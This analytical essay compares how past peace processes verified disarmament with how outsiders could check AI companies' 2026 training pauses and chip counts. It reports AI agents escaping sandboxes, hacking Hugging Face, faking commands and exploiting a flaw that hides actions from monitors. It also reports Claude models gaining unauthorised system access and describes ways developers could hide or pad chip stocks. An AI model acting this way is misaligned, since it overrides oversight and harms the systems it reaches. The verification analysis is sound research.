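The Salvadoran army had a reason to overstate its starting strength, because it had promised to cut its numbers by half. In one place, *Managing Arms in Peace Processes* reports a fall from 63,175 to 28,757 between January 1992 and March 1993, a cut of 54.5%. Elsewhere it puts the army and security forces at about 56,000 when the ceasefire began. Measured from 56,000, the cut was about 49%, slightly less than promised, so whether the army kept its promise depends on which starting figure is used. The two figures may cover different people, and the gap between them doesn't prove that anyone inflated the army's starting strength.

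The evidence of padding was stronger in Nepal, where Maoist rebels ended a ten-year war in 2006 and moved into camps. In early 2007 the UN mission registered 31,318 people there. The Maoists also registered 3,475 weapons, about one for every nine people, according to *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*, part of the Peace Accords Matrix database on peace agreements. The Nepal Army had to lock up as many weapons as the Maoists did, which gave the Maoists a reason to hand over more. The low number therefore suggests that many of the people in the camps had never carried a weapon or that the weapons were somewhere else.

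The mission then interviewed the registered people one by one to establish whether each had been at least 18 on 25 May 2006 and had joined the Maoist army before that date, according to ReliefWeb. Child protection officers from UNICEF and registration staff from the UN Development Programme took part. ReliefWeb's *Nepal* reported that a committee of the UN, the Maoist army and the Nepal Army had approved the procedure, the questionnaire and the number of interviews per day. The Himalayan Times' *UNMIN team interviews 550 more PLA soldiers* describes a day at the first site, when trucks brought fighters from their brigade camp to a team of 120.

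Involving both armies in the design made the results harder for either to reject. The mission also said that any review of disputed cases could use only the criteria in the agreement. But the joint design meant that Maoist officers knew the questions in advance. A commander who wanted to pass off a new recruit as a veteran could have told him which joining date to give.

RAOnline (2007) reproduces the mission's results. The Maoists presented another 932 people during the interviews, which brought the total to 32,250:

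- 19,602 passed.
- 8,640 never came to an interview, and the mission disqualified them automatically.
- 2,973 had been under 18 on the cut-off date.
- 1,035 had joined too late.

The interviews therefore removed 39% of the baseline, but more than two-thirds of those removed were people who hadn't turned up. The absentees may have been villagers who came to be counted and went home, in which case the Maoists had padded their numbers. Or they may have been real fighters whom the Maoists preferred to keep outside the camps. A news report, *UN cuts Maoist army down to size*, raised the possibility that they were still serving the party. The mission struck them off in either case, so it may have removed active soldiers from the count.

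In a recording published in 2009, the Maoists' leader, Pushpa Kamal Dahal, said that his side had inflated its numbers. This casts doubt on the figure of 19,602 as well, because the interviews tested only age and joining date, so someone who had joined in time but never fought could pass.

The Maoists had several reasons to overstate their strength. The government owed monthly allowances to everyone who passed verification, according to a US embassy message published by WikiLeaks, *Cable 07KATHMANDU2138* (2007). The Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization* reports that people who failed also received allowances, and that political delays kept them in the camps. The peace agreement had also promised the fighters either places in the security forces or help returning to civilian life, so a larger army gave the Maoists more to bargain with. A group that inflates its initial count can also send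 the extra people home later and count that as demobilisation.

According to Peace News, only 3,129 former fighters were still waiting to join the security forces by April 2012, less than half of the 6,500 the government was willing to take. That figure doesn't show how many of the others had been genuine fighters, because thousands had chosen to retire.

### Angola's boys and broken rifles

UNITA, the rebel movement led by Jonas Savimbi, agreed in 1994 to send its soldiers to UN-run camps, a process called quartering. The first camp opened in November 1995. By 1 December it held 363 people, many of them "boy soldiers" with weapons that didn't work, according to Human Rights Watch (1996). In late January Savimbi promised the American ambassador to the UN that 16,500 soldiers would be in camps by 8 February, when the Security Council had to decide whether to renew the mission. The camps held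 4,300 soldiers on 31 January.

He was late, but he almost reached the number. A ministerial answer of 22 March in Hansard (1996), the record of the British parliament, put the number of people in the camps at 16,406, of whom 2,126 were under 17. They had handed in 13,276 personal weapons but only 19 artillery pieces and one tank or armoured carrier. Two weeks earlier, the UN Secretary-General had reported that 30 to 40% of the personal weapons were in very poor condition or unserviceable. If that share applied to all 13,276, only 8,000 to 9,300 were in better condition, or about one for every two people in the camps.

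The head of a Red Cross delegation told the Los Angeles Times that UNITA was surrendering mostly rifles and small arms, while observers believed it was hiding its mortars, tanks and artillery in the bush. He called the surrendered weapons "not credible" (*Angola Demobilization More Trickle Than Flow*).

By 7 December 1996 UNITA had handed over 30,180 personal weapons and 4,857 heavier ones that need a crew, according to a later answer in Hansard (1996). But it still hadn't declared that all its troops were in camps. The Angola Peace Monitor (1996) reported that 4,459 people had registered since 19 November while UNITA handed over only 597 personal weapons, about one for every seven or eight arrivals. UNITA had also recently let the UN remove a stockpile that the UN had found at Negage, the site of one of the first camps.

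The UN eventually disarmed about 70,000 people. The Mail & Guardian reported that UNITA still had large numbers of soldiers, and the UN's envoy said UNITA controlled a large part of the country. In June 1997 a smaller mission with 85 military observers took over, and full-scale war resumed the following year.

The UN had recorded people's ages and the condition of their weapons, so it knew that UNITA was sending boys and broken rifles to the camps. But it had no reliable figure for UNITA's whole force, so it couldn't work out how much was missing.

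A percentage can make this problem harder to see. During an earlier attempt at peace, the UN reported in February 1992 that 93% of UNITA's troops had assembled, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization*. By August the figure was 85%. Any soldiers left out of the total for UNITA's troops wouldn't have lowered either percentage. The fall also shows that soldiers who assemble may not stay in the camps.

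### Two clergymen in Northern Ireland

An international commission led by a Canadian general, John de Chastelain, watched the Irish Republican Army (IRA) destroy its weapons in 2005 and made a confidential list of them. The IRA didn't publish an inventory. The commission could verify what the IRA chose to give up but couldn't force it to give up anything. The Peace Accords Matrix cites this as a reason unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, didn't trust the commission.

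In its September report, the text of which appears in The Irish Times' *IICD report*, the commission said that its members had seen "very large quantities of arms" and that the IRA's representative had told them this included everything the IRA had. The commission therefore had direct evidence that the IRA had destroyed the weapons on the list, but the claim that the list was complete came from the IRA.

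To check that claim, the commission used estimates that the British and Irish security forces had given it in 2004. The two countries' estimates agreed, and the commission found its own list consistent with them. But the estimates gave a range of quantities. At a press conference reproduced by CAIN (2005), an archive on the conflict, de Chastelain said this was why the commission had asked the IRA directly whether it was handing over everything.

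In a hypothetical case, if the security forces estimated that the IRA had between 1,000 and 1,400 rifles and the commission saw 1,150 destroyed, the commission's list would be consistent with the estimate, but the IRA could still have kept 250. The agreement between the two police forces would offer little extra reassurance if they had relied on the same informers. The Independent reported that the general and two clergymen who watched with him firmly believed the whole arsenal had gone, but that nobody knew exactly how much the IRA had possessed.

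The clergymen were Harold Good, a former president of the Methodist Church in Ireland, and Alec Reid, a Catholic priest. *Joint Statement by Reverend Harold Good and Father Alec Reid* (Good and Reid, 2005) describes them as independent eyewitnesses. They could tell Protestants and Catholics who distrusted official statements that they had watched the destruction happen over many long days, though neither was there as a weapons expert.

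This didn't satisfy Ian Paisley, who led the largest unionist party. He questioned whether the IRA had helped choose the witnesses and said he was shocked by how little information the commission had given his party (Paisley, 2005, *Statement by Ian Paisley*). Unionists had also demanded photographs, which the IRA refused because it saw them as a way to humiliate it. Nobody took any, according to the news report *IRA weapons decommissioned*.

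Photographs would have helped people who doubted that the IRA had destroyed anything, but they wouldn't have settled whether it had kept some weapons. A picture of 1,150 destroyed rifles can't show whether another 250 are hidden elsewhere. Later doubts were mainly about retained weapons. An article from The Open University notes that intelligence reports challenged the claim of total decommissioning, and in January 2006 the commission published a second report on security assessments it had received about IRA arms. The security forces thus supplied both the estimates that had supported the commission's conclusion and information that cast doubt on it.

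### If a developer did the same

UNITA's method would work well for a developer whose promise counted chips rather than computing power. Suppose its 500,000 H100-equivalents consist of 200,000 old chips, each with 0.3 times the computing power of an H100, and 220,000 new ones, each with twice that of an H100. It could scrap all the old chips and announce that it had retired 200,000 of its 420,000 chips, or 48%. This would remove 60,000 H100-equivalents, or 12% of its computing power, and it might have planned to replace those chips anyway because they used too much electricity.

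The promise in the running example avoids this by using a common unit, but that unit is based on what a working chip can do. If 30 to 40% of the 200,000 H100-equivalents the developer retired were already faulty, as with UNITA's rifles, the real cut would be only 120,000 to 140,000. The verifier would have to run a short test on each board, or on a random sample, before the developer took the boards out of service.

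The developer could also choose which working chips to give up. It might switch off small, scattered sites that are useful for answering customers' questions but poorly connected for training, and keep its largest data centers. It would make the full cut of 200,000 H100-equivalents while losing much less than 40% of its ability to train a new model. The FMLN did something similar when it surrendered most of its rifles and kept most of its ammunition. A verifier who cares about training would therefore want the promise to name the sites that must close.

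A verifier could check for a padded baseline by adapting the two tests used in Nepal, asking whether each board worked on the baseline date and whether the developer owned it by then. A board is easier to test than a person because the verifier can switch it on and compare its serial number with the seller's invoice. Unlike the mission in Nepal, the verifier should keep the exact test and the choice of boards secret until the day of testing.

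The verifier would need a different rule for boards that don't turn up. If the developer failed to present the same share of its stock as the Maoists did of their fighters, about 134,000 H100-equivalents would be missing. Striking them off the list would be right if they had never existed, but if they were running somewhere else, they could train the deleted model again in about 224 days. The verifier should therefore record them as unexplained until the developer shows where they went, and shouldn't count them towards the 200,000.

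An agreement's terms can make padding more or less attractive. If a government paid a developer for each chip it retired, or a rival promised to switch off one chip for each one the developer gave up, the developer would have the same incentive to pad its list that Nepal's allowances created. Paying only for boards that had passed both tests would remove much of the gain from listing broken or undelivered ones.

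A verifier could also make better use of its own estimate than the mission in El Salvador did, by writing the estimate down before seeing the declaration and refusing to certify a declaration that fell well below it. This would catch large omissions but not moderate ones. If the outside estimate were 480,000 to 580,000 H100-equivalents, a declaration of 500,000 would be consistent with it even if the developer had 560,000 and was hiding 60,000 in the leased hall abroad.

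Witnesses might help where a developer refuses to publish its inventory. Two engineers could watch the boards being crushed, keep the inventory confidential, and tell each side whether it matched what they saw. The witnesses would have to be engineers because a layman can recognise a rifle but not a working AI chip. Paisley's complaint about the clergymen suggests that a rival company or government would probably want to choose one of the engineers itself.

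## What outsiders could check when AI companies said they had paused

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that it had stopped some of its work on AI. Nobody had negotiated these pauses, and no inspector had the right to check them. None was a drawdown in the strict sense, because neither company stated how much work it had been doing before or what lower level it would keep to. Most of the announcements described something the company had already done, so outsiders had no promise to test during the pause.

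### OpenAI's two weeks in the summer

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let jobs resume one at a time under new security rules, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026).

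In the same post, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning "on our latest models intended for deployment". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and its developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while the company did smaller-scale training and tests.

The wording had changed slightly by 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the two-week pause as covering "certain frontier training", including some for Astra, the company's next model. OpenAI had held back "certain larger" reinforcement learning runs for longer. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments.

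A company can't restart a run that was only planned, so the two posts don't make clear whether the hold on the large run took any chips out of use. Neither post gives the size of the run or says when the two-week pause started. The pause must have fallen within the five weeks between the attack and 18 August, so an analyst with power readings wouldn't have known which two weeks to examine.

Power readings might not have helped anyway. Suppose the developer in the running example uses 100,000 of its H100-equivalents for reinforcement learning and pauses that work for 14 days. If it switches the chips off, its power use falls by 140 megawatts. If it reassigns them to customers or to another kind of training, its power use hardly changes, even though it has kept its promise. The pause may also only have postponed the work, because the developer could make up the lost 1.4 million chip-days in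 28 days with 50,000 extra chips, if the job can be spread over that many.

A pause limited to models "intended for deployment" also wouldn't cover research models that a company never meant to release. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI told them it had never meant to release as a product. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, but outsiders don't know how many others like it the company has.

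The closest thing to outside confirmation came from a White House official, who told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra's release. This shows that OpenAI told the government much the same as it told the public, but it doesn't show that any training had stopped. The release date had already been unclear, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out, so no one could measure the delay. Reporters could question OpenAI's chief scientist at a briefing on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but they had no records to check his answers against.

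The pause is still plausible. OpenAI had an obvious reason to stop, and it volunteered details that were awkward for a company racing its rivals, such as "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored. But its August and September posts, like the Soviet tank figures, offer only limited corroboration of each other, because they came from the party whose conduct was in question.

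### Anthropic's pauses and the promise it had dropped

At the end of July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had responded by halting other organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking tests. Both kinds of test were running again by 31 August, with new safeguards, but Anthropic gave no dates for either halt.

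Outsiders held part of the evidence in this case. An organisation that tests Anthropic's models knows whether it had access to an unreleased one in August, and a verifier could ask it. Anthropic didn't cite confirmation from any tester. Each tester could vouch only for its own work, so to show that every external test had stopped, a verifier would need a complete list of testers, which would have to come from Anthropic.

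Anthropic also paused its "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models. An environment consists of a set of tasks, the software in which the model attempts them, and the rules for scoring its attempts. The pause lasted "several weeks". Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments remained paused until someone could review them by hand, and others until the software that detects escape attempts was updated.

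The company didn't disclose how many environments it had, how many counted as higher-risk, or how much computing power they used. It did disclose that in April it had frozen all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. But without the total number of environments, that percentage doesn't provide a baseline, and the freeze didn't apply to training. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the post, treats the training pause as more important than the freeze and suggests it was smaller than OpenAI's. That may be right, but neither company published the figures needed to confirm it.

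Journalists covering OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have noticed Anthropic's pause while it was happening. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging. A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. That statement was consistent with pausing some training environments, but readers couldn't have known that Anthropic had done so. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused work only after the post of 31 August. If outsiders can't tell when a company has paused, they also couldn't have known if its claim to have paused was false.

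Anthropic had once made a much broader promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. It committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and Axios reported that it rolled back this commitment in February 2026, five months before it disclosed the incidents. Because the commitment no longer applied that summer, nobody will find out whether it would have required a wider halt.

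A verifier prepared to check the old pledge would have had nothing left to check. When Russia suspended New START, the treaty text stayed the same, so the United States could point to what Russia had stopped doing. An AI drawdown would need similar protection, such as a dated text that the developer can't change alone, or at least notice before a change takes effect. Anthropic wrote that pacing across the industry should be "legible and verifiable", but it described pacing within a single company only as a series of decisions that put safety ahead of speed.

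### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's next pause was broader. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that a research model, training in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, used a configuration error to reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI then halted all training, evaluation and tool-using inference on its top models from 20 September. The source for that scope is SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge.

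The promise was wide in scope but applied only to OpenAI's "most capable" models. OpenAI decides which models those are, and outsiders have no list of its unreleased models. The company could have continued a run on a slightly weaker model without breaking the promise.

OpenAI announced the end of the pause on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the company had resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have believed the pause lasted 22 days longer than it did. OpenAI restarted on the condition that frontier training would have no internet access. It said it would keep this restriction until it had adequate safeguards, so, as with the pause, it set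 no end date.

As evidence that it was safe to resume, OpenAI described tests in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of its research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes (the closed-off spaces meant to contain them), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws they used. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that updated versions of Brotli and a public record of the flaw have since been published.

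That record is the best external evidence from any of the pauses, because outsiders can examine it and OpenAI doesn't control it. It supports the company's claim that it was testing its defences, but it doesn't show whether the training runs stopped on 20 September.

The tests also make it harder to judge how the pause affected the use of computing power. OpenAI spent what Business Standard called a vast amount of computing power on the tests, and said it had used its strongest models. At least some of this work came before the restart, so agents with tools were probably running during a pause that was supposed to cover tool-using inference on the top models. OpenAI may have made an exception for security work, which would be sensible, but a verifier would need to know about it in advance. Otherwise, the verifier couldn't tell from chip activity alone whether OpenAI was testing carefully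 or breaking its promise.

Outside evaluators had some access to OpenAI that year, but it was not for checking the pause. On 22 October, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in 2026. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they hadn't verified this. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements in November for embedded evaluators from four organisations, but their first task was to assess alignment and safeguards rather than past pauses.

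### The records METR received

In METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack, by comparison, outsiders did examine OpenAI's internal records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period they would study, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of their work. The investigators had to ask OpenAI for data because they couldn't retrieve it from its systems themselves.

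For the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought. OpenAI had gathered these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they covered agents the company had already connected with the attack. The investigators noted this limitation in their draft, and OpenAI invited them back. It then gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board where the attackers coordinated. It also gave them a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

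Wijk and colleagues had two sets of records, so they could check for omissions. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity. Nobody published a completeness test like this for the pauses. The test was limited because both sets of records came from OpenAI, and because agents had also communicated in places that the copy of the board didn't cover.

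The investigators couldn't be sure that their records were complete and accurate. On 6 July, OpenAI had replaced the software that hosted an earlier message board, which it said erased the messages there, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. Agents had gained administrator rights over the system holding the main board by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. The investigators found no message that an agent had successfully deleted. They thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the copy much, but they couldn't rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked, all in small and obvious experiments.

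The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They admitted that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. A human auditor would also have too many training records to read and might have to rely on the developer's own model.

The investigation didn't cover the causes of the agents' behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had earlier argued that a full inquiry should address both and might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access that US plane crash investigators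 have. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for sharing so much. They also admitted that the risk of a harsh report discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of their decisions about the text, but they stood by their conclusions.

### Employees as witnesses

Someone who works on a training run knows whether it stopped, so employees could supply evidence that the company doesn't publish. OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, and that this communication was his job. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (Hindustan Times) reported that OpenAI said it had dismissed the three for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and not for raising safety concerns. The researchers disputed this in a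 public letter, and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* argues that OpenAI's remaining employees can't be sure either, since a company that had retaliated would have good reason to deny it. Some employees may decide that talking to an outside evaluator is too risky, so a verifier should be careful about treating their silence as a sign that a pause was genuine.

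### The pauses compared

These gaps are not evidence that a company lied. Iraq had destroyed its anthrax but couldn't prove it, and a company that pauses in a hurry after a security failure may not think to record what it was running the day before. The table compares the pauses with METR's investigation. "None published" means only that the public has nothing to examine.

| Case | Was there a baseline? | Was there an independent count? | Did anyone outside check for omissions? | Was there a defined end? |
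|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week reinforcement learning pause | No | None published | None published | Two weeks, with no start or end date |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | No, the size of the run is unknown | None published | None published | Ended 28 August, after OpenAI judged that its own new requirements were in place |
| Anthropic's halt of external hacking tests | No | None published, though testers could confirm their own part | None published | Over by 31 August, exact date unknown |
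| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training environments | No, the number of environments is unknown | None published | None published | Partly over by 31 August, with some environments still paused |
| OpenAI's September pause | No, there is no public list of the models covered | None published | None published | Ended 1 October, announced 23 October |
| METR's investigation, for comparison | Partly, a copy of the message board | Yes, but from records OpenAI supplied | Yes, by tracing 100 random messages | Yes, a period OpenAI chose |

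## Counting AI chips and confirming that they were switched off or destroyed

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026, neither published how many chips it had been using. Outsiders can still estimate the number, because many companies make, sell, house or power AI chips, and the developer can't edit their records.

### Evidence the developer doesn't hold

A verifier with access to the few companies involved in making AI chips could estimate how many chips exist. In each chip, the silicon that does the calculations is joined to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data quickly. This joining is called packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced silicon and dominates the packaging, three companies make the memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest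 circuits.

Counting packaging and memory would give a better estimate of the number of AI chips than counting silicon. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video, cites an estimate that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced silicon. If inspectors miscounted all advanced silicon by 1%, the error could equal 8% of those companies' chips, while a 1% error in a packaging count would equal about 1%.

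Factory output limits the total number of chips in existence, but the verifier also needs sales records to set one developer's baseline. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them and others through server builders, distributors and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, say there are only a few major distributors but many small resellers. They add that US law generally doesn't hold Nvidia responsible for what happens after a resale unless it knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Invoices for direct sales are therefore good evidence of what a developer received, but records of resales may be incomplete.

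Customs records could help with the leased hall abroad. US exporters must file shipment details electronically before goods leave, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, can read these filings. They show what has been shipped across the border over the years, but some of it may have been moved since, and the filings can be false. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business who is accused of using false end-user papers to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that investigators in this and similar cases had to reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

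Building permits and grid connections limit how many chips a site can run. Suppose the grid connections at all the developer's declared sites add up to 600 megawatts. They can power at most about 430,000 H100-equivalents at once, at 1.4 kilowatts each, so a developer that claims to be running 500,000 would have to explain the difference. Satellite images can show when a building went up and how much cooling it has. Insiders can report what invoices and permits don't show, for example that the developer's list includes 80,000 H100-equivalents of dead boards and undelivered chips.

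The verifier also has to decide whether to count the chips a developer owns or the chips it uses. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A baseline built from purchases would give OpenAI almost no chips, so an agreement with such a company should measure the chips it uses, and the verifier would need records from the companies that rent them out.

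### Known chips, new chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verifier's work into three tasks. The verifier has to make sure that chips already being monitored are used within the rules, that newly made chips are monitored too, and that no large group of existing chips stays hidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to show how much outsiders have been able to trace. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It had located the buildings that house only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which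 they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit doesn't constrain the developer in the example very much, since it is twice the developer's entire declared stock.

Epoch AI's newer *AI Chip Owners* figures still describe the located sites as a minority of the world's AI computing power. The figures for China leave out smuggled chips, which presumably appear under some other buyer's name. The September 2026 explorer adds estimates of how much computing power five developers use, including 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic at the end of 2025. These estimates help with baselines but don't show where the chips are. The amount of untraced computing power is also uncertain because some chips are more powerful than others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one of Nvidia's GB200 chips as about 2.5 H100s.

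Satellites are useful for finding large data centres. Those above about 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents, usually have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Such a data centre might cover only 2,000 square metres, but a cooling tower would make it stand out, because just 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have one. A data centre with a tenth of that capacity is harder to distinguish because it can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container.

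The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single image classifier by Joshua Clymer. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. The limit could also be lower for an intelligence agency with better images, or higher if the owner disguises the building. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents when the owner is actively concealing them, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

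In the running example, the 60,000 undeclared H100-equivalents in the leased hall would draw 84 megawatts. A satellite would probably find the hall, but the image wouldn't show whose chips were inside. If the developer spread the chips across nine halls, each hall would draw 9.3 megawatts and might escape notice. The chips could still be useful for training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that advances in distributed training will let many data centres work as one, and they recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret buildings.

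The number of buildings to check also rises steeply as the cluster shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Electricity records become less useful, because few customers draw a steady 10 megawatts (some cryptocurrency mines do), while millions of ordinary businesses use as much as a 100-kilowatt cluster. A small site also has fewer employees who might report it.

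This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Once inspectors are on site, a smaller cluster is no harder to monitor, and new chips have to come from known factories. They reason that, in the worst case, governments could cut the power to a monitored site or stop production. They consider only whether this is technically feasible, not the legal and commercial obstacles. But the problem of size is hard to avoid, because the strictest of the eight proposals they compare would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. That threshold is about 600 times smaller than the clusters that satellites can reliably find.

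### A chip balance for the example

Public data can't establish exactly how much compute a developer started with. To estimate OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, Epoch AI started from the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had disclosed. It allowed for rounding and for a 10% chance that the figure included cooling, then divided the power among the types of chip Nvidia had been selling. It arrived at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, about a quarter below or above the central estimate.

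A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million, which agrees with the main estimate. This is encouraging because the main estimate relies on OpenAI's own power figure. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gave 506,000, about a third more than the power method's 384,000.

If an estimate of 500,000 chips for the example developer had the same relative error as the main estimate, the true number could be from about 359,000 to 627,000. That range includes the true counts for both the developer that padded its list (420,000) and the one that hid a hall (560,000).

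A verifier with access to suppliers' invoices could do much better. The balance below uses invented figures for the developer with the hidden hall, and the errors are standard deviations.

| Item | H100-equivalents | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Bought directly from chipmakers | 430,000 | 4,300 |
| Bought through server builders and resellers | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| Sold but not yet installed | −20,000 | 10,000 |
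| Scrapped or returned | −10,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected in the racks | 560,000 | 20,000 |
| Declared and found in the racks | 500,000 | |
| Missing | 60,000 | 20,000 |

The errors are independent, so the verifier adds their squares and takes the square root, which gives a combined error of about 20,000 H100-equivalents. Most of this comes from the resellers, and the next largest error comes from timing. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and Epoch AI assumes that chips then take between half a quarter and two quarters to enter use. At any time, a developer that buys 20,000 H100-equivalents a quarter would have 10,000 to 40,000 that were sold but aren't yet in use.

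To keep false alarms to 5%, the verifier should act only when more than about 33,000 H100-equivalents are missing. It would then have a 91% chance of catching a developer that hid 60,000, but only a 26% chance of catching one that hid 20,000. Better reseller records would help most. Cutting the error in those records from 16,000 to 4,000 H100-equivalents would reduce the total error to about 12,600 and raise the chance of catching a developer that hid 20,000 to about 48%.

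The balance would still add up if a subsidiary that nobody had linked to the developer had bought the 60,000 chips. They would then appear only in a worldwide balance, as 6% of the roughly one million chips that nobody can trace.

The invoices are less useful for detecting a padded list. They would show which listed chips the supplier hadn't yet delivered, but not which delivered boards had failed. Someone has to switch the boards on to find the failed ones.

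### Checking the racks that the developer declares

Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing security cameras, if governments gave them access. The treaty inspectors described earlier did much the same with missiles.

An accurate count requires inspectors to recognise real chips. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe the allegation that dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers replaced the missing ones during an inspection, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. They recommend that the company submit its representatives' credentials in advance and that inspectors verify them on arrival, check the labels for tampering, and confirm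 that the equipment works.

Serial numbers are therefore a quick first check. A stronger check uses the secret key inside each advanced AI chip, which lets the chip prove its identity by answering a challenge. The chip has to be running to do this, so the verifier should test a sample of the 5,000 racks before the developer switches them off. After that, the verifier could not use this check to distinguish the racks from the dummy servers.

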